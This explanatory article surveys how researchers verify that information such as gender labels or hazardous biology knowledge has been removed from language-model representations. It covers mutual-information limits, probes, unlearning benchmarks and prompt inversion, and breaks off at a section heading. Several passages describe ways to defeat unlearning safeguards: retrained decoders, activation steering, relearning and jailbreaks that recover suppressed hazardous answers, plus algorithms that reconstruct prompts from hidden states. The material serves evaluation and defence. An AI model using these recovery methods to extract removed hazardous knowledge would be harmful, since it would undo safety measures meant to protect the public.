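# Verifying that harmful information has been removed from neural representations

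## What it means for information to be removed

A neural network trained on large amounts of text learns things its developers may later want to remove, such as a private person's details or the steps for growing a dangerous virus. Researchers have built many techniques for removing such information from a trained network. Verifying that a technique worked is a separate task, and it is difficult partly because people use "removed" to mean at least three different things.

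A neural network stores what it learns from its training data in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. When the network processes a text, each layer computes a vector of activations (a hidden state, or representation) and passes it to the next layer. At the end of a language model, a decoder converts the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Information can therefore be found both in the weights, which are the same for every input, and in the hidden states, which hold what the network has computed about a particular input.

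Concept erasure changes representations so that nobody can predict from them a chosen property of the input, called the concept label. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights with the aim of making it lose chosen knowledge. Researchers in both fields check their work with probes, which are separate predictors, often very small, trained on frozen representations to recover a label or a text.

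### Two running cases

The standard example of concept erasure is gender in text embeddings, which are representations that developers store and reuse in place of the text. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used 399,423 web biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. They ran every biography through BERT, an early language model from Google, and kept the final hidden state. A small neural network trained as a probe then predicted gender from these vectors with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for random prediction. Software that uses these vectors to sort job applicants could therefore take gender into account even if nobody designed it to.

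Hazardous biology is the unlearning case that matters most to safety researchers. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions that are close to weapons knowledge without revealing it, on subjects such as past bioweapons programmes and the reconstruction of viruses from genetic sequences. The published version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues also built an unlearning method that disrupts a model's hidden states whenever it reads hazardous text. The method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and by only 1.5 points on a test of general knowledge. The published paper presents a similar method, called RMU, which is the subject of much of the later argument.

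Two other benchmarks are often used. TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and a model must unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. In MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), a model must unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and is scored on six criteria, including verbatim copying and general usefulness.

### Entropy and mutual information

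Entropy measures uncertainty. A variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y) has entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average: I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R), where H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once R is known.

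If a question has two equally likely answers, 1948 and 1949, someone who knows nothing else faces one bit of uncertainty. If R always reveals the answer, I(R;Y) is one bit. If R is a hint that is right 89% of the time, about half a bit of uncertainty remains, so R carries half a bit. A hint that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits, so an amount of information that looks negligible can still make guesses noticeably more accurate than chance.

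Mutual information is zero only when R and Y are independent, so that R has exactly the same distribution whichever answer is true. The measure also puts no limit on the computation needed to get the information out. Suppose R contains two binary digits. The first is a random coin flip. The second copies the first if the answer is 1948 and reverses it if the answer is 1949. Each digit alone is pure noise, yet comparing them gives the answer every time, and I(R;Y) is the full bit. (A related measure, usable information, counts only what a named family of predictors can extract.)

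### Three claims under one word

People who edit embeddings usually take removal to mean *label independence*. Let R be the representation of a randomly drawn input and Z its concept label, here the gender of the person in the biography. Label independence means that the mutual information I(R;Z) is 0, so vectors from women's biographies follow exactly the same distribution as vectors from men's. Many erasure methods aim for a weaker condition, commonly linear guardedness, which rules out only linear predictors of the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover it.

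Concern about weapons leads to a different claim, *fact independence*, which Deeb and Roger (2024) made precise in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In two worlds that differ only in the true answer, a developer trains a model with weights θ and then applies an unlearning procedure U. The finished weights will differ somewhat because training is partly random, but if U has removed the fact, nobody could tell from them which world they came from. With Y standing for the answer, the condition is that the mutual information I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

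Deeb and Roger limit this definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Common sense is enough to rule out that the World Health Organization was founded a million years ago, and unlearning should not have to remove common sense. Only one of the two worlds exists, and no definition can change that. A developer has weights from the world where the answer is 1948 and cannot sample weights from the other, so in practice Deeb and Roger use accuracy over many held-out facts as a stand-in.

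Privacy law has pushed researchers toward defining removal as *retraining equivalence*. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine learning researchers often read this right as applying to trained models too, though lawyers still dispute this. Researchers usually divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), defines exact equivalence as the unlearned model having the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Looser versions require only similar weights or similar behaviour.

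An outsider may be unable to check retraining equivalence, even though it sounds like the most concrete of these claims. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes such definitions as generally not auditable, since the retrained model is usually unknown. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same model, so closeness to a retrained model cannot by itself prove that unlearning took place.

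### Where the claims come apart

None of these claims implies another. For example, a network might be given a biography that begins "She trained as a surgeon in Leeds", about someone it has never encountered. Its weights contain no fact about her, so fact independence holds. A developer could also satisfy retraining equivalence perfectly by deleting every such biography from the training data and retraining. The hidden state would still reveal her gender, because the input contains the word "She".

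Suppose the concept label is the letter of the correct option in a WMDP question. A model could store the relevant biology in its early layers and have a later layer output the same blank vector whenever a question is about that biology. Label independence would then hold at the later layer. Fact independence would fail, because anyone with the weights can remove the blanking step. Retraining equivalence would also fail, because a model that never saw the material would have no blanking step. Something close to this may happen in practice. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) can still get the models to give the hazardous answers.

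A model can also match a retrained one and still contain the fact. If a developer deletes one article on the founding of the World Health Organization and retrains, the new model will probably learn the year from another article. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person who wants a song or book removed cannot know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus support it. Even deleting every direct statement of the fact may not be enough, because the year can be inferred from a report on the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that facts often remain recoverable through this kind of reasoning over related knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) likewise explains that a developer can remove every copyrighted image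 of Spiderman, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like him.

Many unlearning methods lower the probability the model assigns to the forget set, but they can also lower it too far, below that of comparable text the model never saw. The contents may be gone, but the unusually low probability is evidence that they were once in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has unlearned a patient's record. Anyone who can tell that the record was once in the training data can link the patient to the disease. Of the eight methods they tested, only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training set.

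It is therefore risky to rank the claims from weakest to strongest. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) does this, with suppressed outputs at the bottom, weakened representations above them, and equivalence to a model trained without the forget set at the top. It says that a defence at the top level would hold against every class of adversary, but that would follow only if the forget set contained every document relevant to the hazard. For dangerous knowledge, the relevant claim is fact independence. A patient who wants no trace of having been in the training data needs something closer to retraining equivalence.

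### Suppression

An evaluator can most easily observe that a model has stopped giving an answer, but this does not by itself show that the information has been removed. The information may only be suppressed, meaning that the model still holds it but no longer outputs it. Bogen and colleagues argue that much confusion in law and policy comes from treating suppression and removal as interchangeable. In the simplest case, raised by Maini and colleagues, a model always declines to discuss a given person, which it could do whether it holds complete information about that person or none.

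Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's hidden state can hold arbitrarily more information about a sensitive answer than its output does. The decoder computes a score for each token from the hidden state, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the hidden state encodes the answer along a direction v, and moving along v raises all the scores equally. Then the output reveals nothing about the answer, even though the hidden state still fully encodes it.

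Their theorem also covers decoders that respond only slightly to changes along v. Suppose a unit step along v changes each score by at most ε, apart from a shift common to all scores. Given the prompt, the output then contains at most ε² · Var(μ) of information about the answer, where μ is the signal along v. The hidden state contains at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ) measures how spread out the signal is and τ² is the variance of the noise around it, which the proof assumes is Gaussian. This lower bound does not depend on ε, so an unlearning method can reduce the information in the output to zero by adjusting only the decoder, without lowering the bound for the hidden state.

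The theorem shows that such models are possible, not that existing methods produce them. To test existing methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained new decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models, using 80% of the forget questions and testing on the rest. One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. A model treated with a method called NPO answered 2004, while a decoder attached to one of its later layers produced 2005. One correct year could be luck, but across the news articles as a whole, the new decoders recovered substantial passages from several layers, even though the models reproduced almost nothing verbatim at the output.

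In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without training a decoder. They translated the TOFU task into several languages, unlearned it, and then shifted the model's hidden states along a single direction while it answered. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. A single direction can encode very little of the answers to hundreds of questions about invented people, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

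### What a search can and cannot prove

Processing a representation R cannot add information about a label Z: for any predictor g, I(g(R);Z) ≤ I(R;Z). If a probe predicts gender from the representations of new biographies with 99.4% accuracy, those representations must contain information about gender. This inference holds only if the tester did not supply the information. If someone retrains a model on the facts being tested and it then answers correctly, its answers don't show whether it contained those facts before.

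A failed search does not prove that the information is gone. It shows only that one predictor, trained in one way on one set of data, did not find it. In the earlier example of a representation made of two digits that are each pure noise, logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would learn to answer "fifty-fifty" to every input, even though the two digits together contain the full bit. Saillenfest and Lemberger brought their gender probe down to 54.1% with one setting of their erasure method, barely above chance. That is a good result, but on its own it does not show whether the label is gone or a better probe would find it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes this criticism of existing nonlinear methods in general.

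WMDP shows that failing to find information in a model can easily mislead. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on their unlearned models, got accuracy only slightly better than chance, and took this as a sign that their unlearning method, RMU, did more than mask the knowledge. The inference was reasonable but has not held up well. Reisizadeh and colleagues found considerable leakage from RMU once their probes could generate free text instead of choosing among four options. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on other facts and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. They don't claim that passing their own test would prove removal. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on some facts would not expose the rest.

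Every successful extraction thus gives a lower bound on the information that remains. Certifying removal requires an upper bound, which no number of failed probes can prove. If someone could prove that I(R;Z) is at most 0.01 bits for an evenly split label, then no predictor, including those not yet invented, could be right more than about 56% of the time.

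## What finite data can prove about mutual information

An evaluator has only a finite sample from the true distribution of a network's representations, such as the 399,423 biographies in the gender example. Any claim about mutual information must therefore rest on that sample and the evaluator's assumptions. Without assumptions, a sample can prove that a modest amount of information is present, but it usually can't prove that information is absent, no matter how large the sample is.

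### A ceiling on lower bounds

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved a limit on any procedure that computes a lower bound on the mutual information between two variables from N samples. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from, and N is at least 50, then the procedure returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.) With 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits, even if the two variables share thousands of bits. With 10,000 times as much data, it would rise only to 60 bits.

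The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in the same paper's companion theorem on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P, and it is large when P often produces things that are rare under Q. Mutual information is the special case in which P is the distribution of genuine pairs, such as a representation and its own label, and Q is the distribution of shuffled pairs, in which each representation gets the label of a random other one.

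Consider an evaluator who knows P exactly but has only N samples from Q. McAllester and Stratos construct a decoy distribution that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under the decoy as under P, so the divergence between P and the decoy is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, all N draws from the decoy come from Q, and the evaluator can't distinguish the decoy from Q. So if a procedure returns a lower bound above ln N on samples from Q, it also does so on samples from the decoy at least a quarter as often, and there the bound is wrong. A procedure that may be wrong only 1% of the time can therefore exceed ln N on samples from Q at most 4% of the time.

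This argument makes the odd assumption that the evaluator knows how the two variables behave together but not how each behaves alone. McAllester and Stratos derive the bound of 2 ln N + 5 differently. Two discrete variables cannot share more information than either one contains, so a lower bound on their mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy of each. (Continuous variables are handled by sorting their values into bins.) McAllester and Stratos then take any distribution, keep the probabilities of its most likely values, and spread the remaining probability evenly over a finite list of rare values whose length is a multiple of N². The entropy of this flattened distribution is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. As in the birthday problem, N draws from either the original or the flattened distribution will almost never include the same rare value twice. The pattern of repeats therefore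 looks the same for both, so a procedure that gave the original an entropy above that of the flattened version would overstate the entropy of the flattened version.

### The error in MINE

The theorem contradicted a published result. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, had introduced an estimator called MINE, which trains a neural network T to score pairs of values. For any such network,

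I(X;Z) ≥ E[T over genuine pairs] − ln E[e^T over shuffled pairs],

where E stands for the average, and the best possible T makes the two sides equal. MINE adjusts T to make the right-hand side as large as possible on the available samples. Belghazi and colleagues also stated a theorem about how many samples this takes. If all scores lie between −M and M, the required number grows only polynomially with M, which would make even very large amounts of information measurable with a manageable sample.

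McAllester and Stratos traced the mistake to a single step in the appendix. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, and the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the range of the quantity being averaged. Belghazi and colleagues applied it to e^T but used the range of T, so the number of samples required actually grows exponentially with M. If M is 10, T spans 20 units while e^T spans about 22,000, and the inequality requires more than a million times as many samples for e^T as it would for T.

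Suppose one shuffled pair in a million gets a score T of 20 and all the others get 0. The rare pairs then contribute about 485 to the average of e^T, and the others contribute about 1. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare ones, in which case the estimate is about 6 nats too high. MINE's reported lower bound can therefore exceed the true mutual information. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds that apply to MINE and account for the limited size of the network, but these bounds hold only under stated conditions, not for every distribution.

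McAllester and Stratos proposed a different estimator, without the guarantee. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, H(X) − H(X|Y), and they estimate each by training a model to predict X and measuring its average loss on samples. A model's true average loss is never below the entropy, so each estimate is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. The difference between the two estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because it can be too high or too low depending on which model's loss exceeds the corresponding entropy by more.

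The estimator still worked well in tests. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while MINE gave 34.6. The researchers tuned every method against the true value, which nobody could do in a real case. The estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled articles, which share no information. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the second estimate is off by at least 2.4 bits. That error is small compared with 120 bits, but it is more than twice the total information in a yes-or-no label.

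### Why a binary concept is different

McAllester and Stratos's ceiling on the mutual information an evaluator can prove from finite data does not matter for a concept like gender in the biographies data. Even with only 50 samples, the ceiling is about 18 bits. A label with two values has at most one bit of entropy, so a representation can carry at most one bit about it, and at most 4.8 bits about the 28 occupations. The gender probe's 99.4% accuracy already implies at least 0.94 bits. The ceiling does matter to someone who wants to prove that a hidden state preserves most of a long text.

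Certifying removal instead requires an upper bound on the mutual information. For a binary label, the mutual information is trivially at most one bit, and the question is whether data can ever establish a tighter bound.

### Coin flips and lookup tables

Let π(r) be the probability that the label is 1 when the representation is r. Mutual information depends on how far π(r) differs from the overall frequency of label 1. If half of all labels are 1, the mutual information is zero when π(r) is 0.5 for almost every r, and one bit when π(r) is always 0 or 1. Proving an upper bound therefore means proving that π(r) stays close to 0.5.

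Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied how precisely anyone can estimate π(r). She considered procedures that use n labeled examples to produce an interval for π at a new point. The interval has to contain the true value with a chosen probability, say 90%, whatever the distribution. She proved that when the features have no point masses, meaning that no single vector has positive probability, the interval must also contain the new point's label, which is 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

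This makes the intervals nearly useless when labels are noisy. If every label is a fair coin flip, the true probability is always 0.5, but by Barber's formula for the minimum width, the intervals must be at least 0.9 wide on average, out of a possible 1. The formula does not include the number of samples, so a larger sample does not lower this minimum.

Comparing two worlds shows why. In the first, someone flips a fair coin to choose the label each time a representation appears. The label is independent of the representation, so the mutual information is 0 bits. In the second, before any data exist, someone divides the space of possible vectors into a trillion equally likely cells and flips a fair coin once per cell to choose one label for all the vectors in it. The exact vector then determines the label, and since about half the cells have each label, the mutual information is very close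 to 1 bit.

An evaluator then draws 10,000 labeled vectors. The chance that at least two fall in the same cell is about 1 in 20,000. If none do, the labels in the second world come from 10,000 separate coin flips, exactly as in the first, so no statistical test can tell the samples apart. Suppose a procedure returns a valid upper bound on the mutual information 95% of the time under every distribution. In the second world it must return practically a full bit about 95% of the time, whichever table is in use. It will do the same in the first world, where the true mutual information is zero, because the samples look the same. A larger sample doesn't help, because the cells can always be made smaller.

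A network is unlikely to assign genders to vectors by coin flips, as the table does, but the evaluator would have to assume that the representation contains nothing similar. Some erasure methods make that assumption hard to defend. If a developer trains an eraser until a set of probes fails, the eraser may learn to scramble the label instead of deleting it, because either change defeats the probes.

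### When values repeat

Computers store vectors with finite precision, so every stored vector has a nonzero probability of occurring. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed that this rarely helps the evaluator. The intervals cannot become narrow if the effective number of distinct values, meaning how many it takes to cover most of the probability, is much larger than the square of the sample size.

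The square comes from counting pairs of samples that share the same vector. The two labels in such a pair will agree half the time if labels are coin flips, and every time if they come from a fixed table. Only these repeats can distinguish the two cases. With 10,000 samples from a million equally likely vectors, about 50 pairs will share a vector. About 25 of those pairs will agree if the labels are coin flips, and all 50 will agree if they come from a table, so the evaluator can easily tell which is true despite never having seen 99% of the possible vectors. With a trillion possible vectors, there will almost certainly be no repeats.

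Telling the extremes apart is much easier than giving a precise answer. Lee and Barber found that the narrowest possible intervals have a width on the order of M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where M is the effective number of values and n is the sample size. For a million values and 10,000 samples, this is about 0.3, ignoring constant factors. They also showed that knowing the distribution of the features does not help, so a developer who runs a network on unlimited unlabeled text and learns exactly which vectors it produces still can't prove any more about the labels.

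For the 399,423 biographies, the square of the sample size is about 160 billion. People write biographies in far more ways than that, and few sentences about real careers recur word for word, so the number of possible embeddings will normally exceed this limit.

### Hidden states determine the input

Vectors that rarely repeat cause a second problem. If every text gets its own vector, the vector identifies the text, and the text often contains the label.

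Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues turned this observation into a short proof in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). At the time, many researchers trained probes on BERT to measure how much information its representations contained about grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representation. Computing the representation R from a sentence S cannot add information about a grammatical label, so I(R;label) ≤ I(S;label). Under their assumption, some function turns R back into S, and applying it cannot add information either, so I(S;label) ≤ I(R;label). The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and an evaluator can know this without training a probe.

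Pimentel and colleagues' experiments also show how far estimates can be from the true quantity. BERT's vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence, and by the same argument it must contain at least as much information about the word's grammatical role as a fixed vector that ignores context. Yet in Turkish their probes extracted 0.13 bits less from BERT than from fixed word vectors. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data, and concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract rather than how much there is.

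*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that no two texts share a representation in a decoder-only transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. This had been a plausible but unproved assumption. "Injective" means that different inputs always produce different outputs. The theorem applies to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it holds with probability one over the network's random starting weights.

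The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a special kind of smooth function, and so is the distance. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by describing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the hidden states collide, meaning that they are identical. They also show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot squash it into a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a related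 proof for each layer of an untrained transformer, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from hidden states to the model's output probabilities.

These theorems assume real numbers with infinitely many digits, and on real hardware they cannot hold for every possible prompt. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates, which take up about 65,000 bits at the usual precision. Its longest prompts can contain over two million bits, so some of them must share a hidden state. For ordinary prompts, however, collisions seem to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of hidden states from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. Rounding the weights to four bits did not produce any either.

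Attackers can recover text from hidden states in practice, which the uniqueness of each vector does not by itself guarantee. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus each candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate that reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Both methods need the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in the prompt. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last position alone remains unsolved.

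### What this means for removal

When the input determines a property, these results give the mutual information before any measurement. If a biography contains the word "She", and the hidden state identifies the biography, then the hidden state contains everything the biography reveals about gender. Ordinary training can make the label harder to find, but it can't change I(R;Z), so any certificate stating that I(R;Z) had fallen to zero would be false.

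Editing representations after the network has computed them can get around the theorem. Replacing every vector with the same one removes all the information. A smaller edit, such as deleting one direction out of several hundred, makes two vectors identical only if they differed in that direction alone, so nearly all texts will still have distinct vectors. To reduce mutual information by a meaningful amount, an edit must give many texts with different labels the same vector, or add noise that makes their vectors hard to tell apart.

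Injectivity does not guarantee that stored facts can be recovered. In the earlier example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 in one world and in 1949 in the other. If someone asks a model from each world for the year, both models receive the same prompt. Injectivity guarantees that an attacker could reconstruct the question from the hidden state, but the question does not contain the answer. The theorem compares different prompts in a model with fixed weights. It does not imply that different training data lead to different weights, or that anyone could recover the data from the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues draw this distinction when they discuss Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters are not personal data. They object that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise" and deserve the same legal protection as the text,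 but they note that the commissioner's analysis was about training data in the weights.

A stored fact can be removed completely, which is generally not possible for a property of the input. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the weights, and processing cannot add information. If the weights are independent of the year, and whoever wrote the prompt did not know the year, then every hidden state is independent of it too. Proving complete removal from data is even harder for a stored fact, though, because the evaluator has weights from only one of the two worlds, which amounts to a sample of one.

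### Usable information

One reply to this is that mutual information measures the wrong thing. An adversary with the same 10,000 samples as the evaluator could not predict new labels from the lookup table either, so the full bit of information would be useless to them. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring only the information that a particular kind of observer can extract.

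Their motivating example is an army that intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. To an analyst who cannot break it, they are worth nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore start by choosing a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains about a label Z is the smallest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

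H_V(Z|R) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Z|R)],

where f(Z|R) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing R. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores R:

I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family it can be far lower. In the earlier example of two random digits that reveal the answer only when someone compares them, the usable information is zero for linear classifiers and one bit for any family that can make the comparison. (When it is zero for linear classifiers, the representation satisfies linear guardedness.)

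Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, because anyone with unlimited computation could already have decrypted it, but it can raise the usable information from almost nothing to everything in the message. The same is true of a network's layers, which turn raw text into a form from which a simple predictor can read off an answer.

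In return, a finite sample can now give an upper bound. Xu and colleagues proved that if the logarithms of all predicted probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N samples differs from the true usable information by at most

4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The second term is small for realistic samples. It is about 0.06 bits with 400,000 examples, predictions between 1% and 99%, and 95% confidence. The first term, ℜ_N, is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. For linear classifiers, it shrinks as the sample grows. The family of all functions includes lookup tables, which can fit any set of labels perfectly as long as no vector repeats, so the family's complexity never shrinks.

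The guarantee depends on finding the best predictor in the family. Standard algorithms do this reliably for logistic regression, but nobody can tell whether training a deep network has found the best one. A poor predictor makes the usable information look lower than it is, so an evaluator could get a reassuringly low estimate by training the network badly.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance which adversary the bound should cover. A bound for linear classifiers does not cover an adversary who uses a small neural network, or even one who processes the representation before applying a linear classifier, since processing can create usable information. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run its remaining layers on a hidden state, or use its weights to recover the prompt and read the word "She". A realistic family of classifiers for such an adversary has to include the model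 itself.

Some researchers who report mutual information are probably measuring usable information already. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) showed that common tests of whether an image classifier has unlearned a class of pictures are easy to fool. They changed only the classifier's last layer, which took 6.2 seconds, so that it never named the class. Every feature the network had learned about the class was still there, yet of the six methods they compared, this one best resisted attacks that try to tell which images were in the training data. As a better test, they proposed the Information Difference Index, which estimates the mutual information between a network's intermediate features and the labels to be forgotten.

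If the class is cats, however, a network that has never seen a cat will still normally give different pictures different features. Its features then identify the picture, so their true mutual information with the label "cat" is as high as in a network trained on thousands of cats. Any difference in the index between two such networks must reflect how easily the estimator can extract the label. A later paper, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), describes the index as relying on the accuracy of a retrained linear head, which fits this reading. The index can still be a useful measure of how well a network recognizes cats, but a low value doesn't mean that the features have lost the information.

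### Assumptions that restore upper bounds

To bound what any adversary could extract, not just those in a specified family, an evaluator has to either assume that the representations have some property or change them so that they do.

One option is to assume that π(r) is smooth, so that nearby vectors have similar label probabilities. This rules out the lookup table, whose labels change at random from one tiny cell to the next. Barber notes that if the degree of smoothness is known, the error of the best methods shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness and d is the number of coordinates. The assumption works well with a few coordinates but not with hundreds. Vectors from the smaller version of BERT have 768, so if β is 1, halving the error takes 2^770 (more than 10^231) times as much data. The evaluator also has to know β beforehand, because they can't reliably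 estimate it from the data.

Another option is to limit the number of values a representation can take. A developer might replace each vector with the closest entry in a list of 1,000 standard vectors and release only the entry's number. With 400,000 biographies, each entry would appear 400 times on average, and the evaluator could count how often each label occurs with each entry.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of values the variables can take. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) worked out, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples it takes to distinguish zero mutual information from mutual information of at least ε when both variables have finitely many values. For a variable with a million values, a binary label and an ε of 0.01, their formula gives about four million samples. For a representation of 100 yes-or-no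 features, which can take 2^100 values, it gives roughly 7 × 10²² with the same label and ε.

Finally, a developer can add random noise to every vector before releasing it. Noise blurs neighboring cells together, so a lookup table with cells much smaller than the noise becomes unreadable. Adding noise also gives an upper bound on mutual information without any labeled data. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel implies that a vector with d coordinates, average squared size P per coordinate and Gaussian noise of variance σ² can carry at most (d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits about anything. The developer can enforce a value of P by shrinking any vector that is too long.

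This bound limits useful information as well as harmful information, so relying on it alone makes the vectors much less useful. Lowering it to 0.01 bits for 768 coordinates would require noise with a variance about 55,000 times P, which would make the vectors useless for sorting job applicants or anything else. The bound also applies only to a single noisy copy. If a service adds fresh noise each time someone submits the same biography, an adversary can collect many copies and average most of the noise away.

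## What probes show when they fail and when they succeed

To train a probe, an evaluator runs many labeled texts through a network without changing the network's weights and records the hidden state that a chosen layer produces for each text. The evaluator then fits the probe to predict each text's label from its hidden state. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

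Evaluators should judge a probe only by its score on examples held out from training, because a linear probe with 768 coordinates can almost always fit 769 vectors perfectly, even if their labels are random. They also have to split the data carefully. If tweets by the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to identify the author and match them to their gender without learning anything about gender in general.

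### Turning accuracy into bits

Fano's inequality converts a probe's error rate into a lower bound on mutual information. If the label Z has two values and the probe is wrong with probability e, then

I(R;Z) ≥ H(Z) − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e).

The term h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The proof uses two facts. First, the label Z has only two values, so anyone who knows the probe's guess and whether it is wrong can work out the label. The uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the guess is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is at most h(e). Second, the probe computes its guess from R, and processing cannot add information, so R carries at least as much information about Z as the guess does.

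If the two labels are equally common and the probe is right 90% of the time, h(0.1) is 0.47 bits, so the representation contains at least 0.53 bits about the label. The bound is 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.92 bits at 99%. The inequality holds for any probe, however poorly designed, but e has to be the true error rate. If a probe scores 90% on 1,000 test examples, its true accuracy is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which lowers the bound to 0.42 bits.

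A probe's accuracy has to be compared with that of a constant guess. If 95% of the labels are the same, a probe that always gives that label is right 95% of the time, and the inequality correctly gives zero bits. Accuracy can also understate how much information the vectors carry. Suppose half the vectors reveal the label with certainty and the rest reveal nothing about it. The best probe is right 75% of the time, which gives a bound of 0.19 bits, although the vectors carry half a bit on average. An evaluator who scores the probe's probabilities instead of its guesses, as in the definition of usable information, would find the full half bit.

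The information a representation contains about a balanced label also has an upper limit of 1 − 2e* bits, where e* is the error rate of the best possible predictor. If e* were 44%, the representation would contain at most 0.12 bits. But a probe's error rate only shows that e* is no higher, so a probe that is wrong half the time is compatible with anything from zero bits to one.

### When the adversary fails during training

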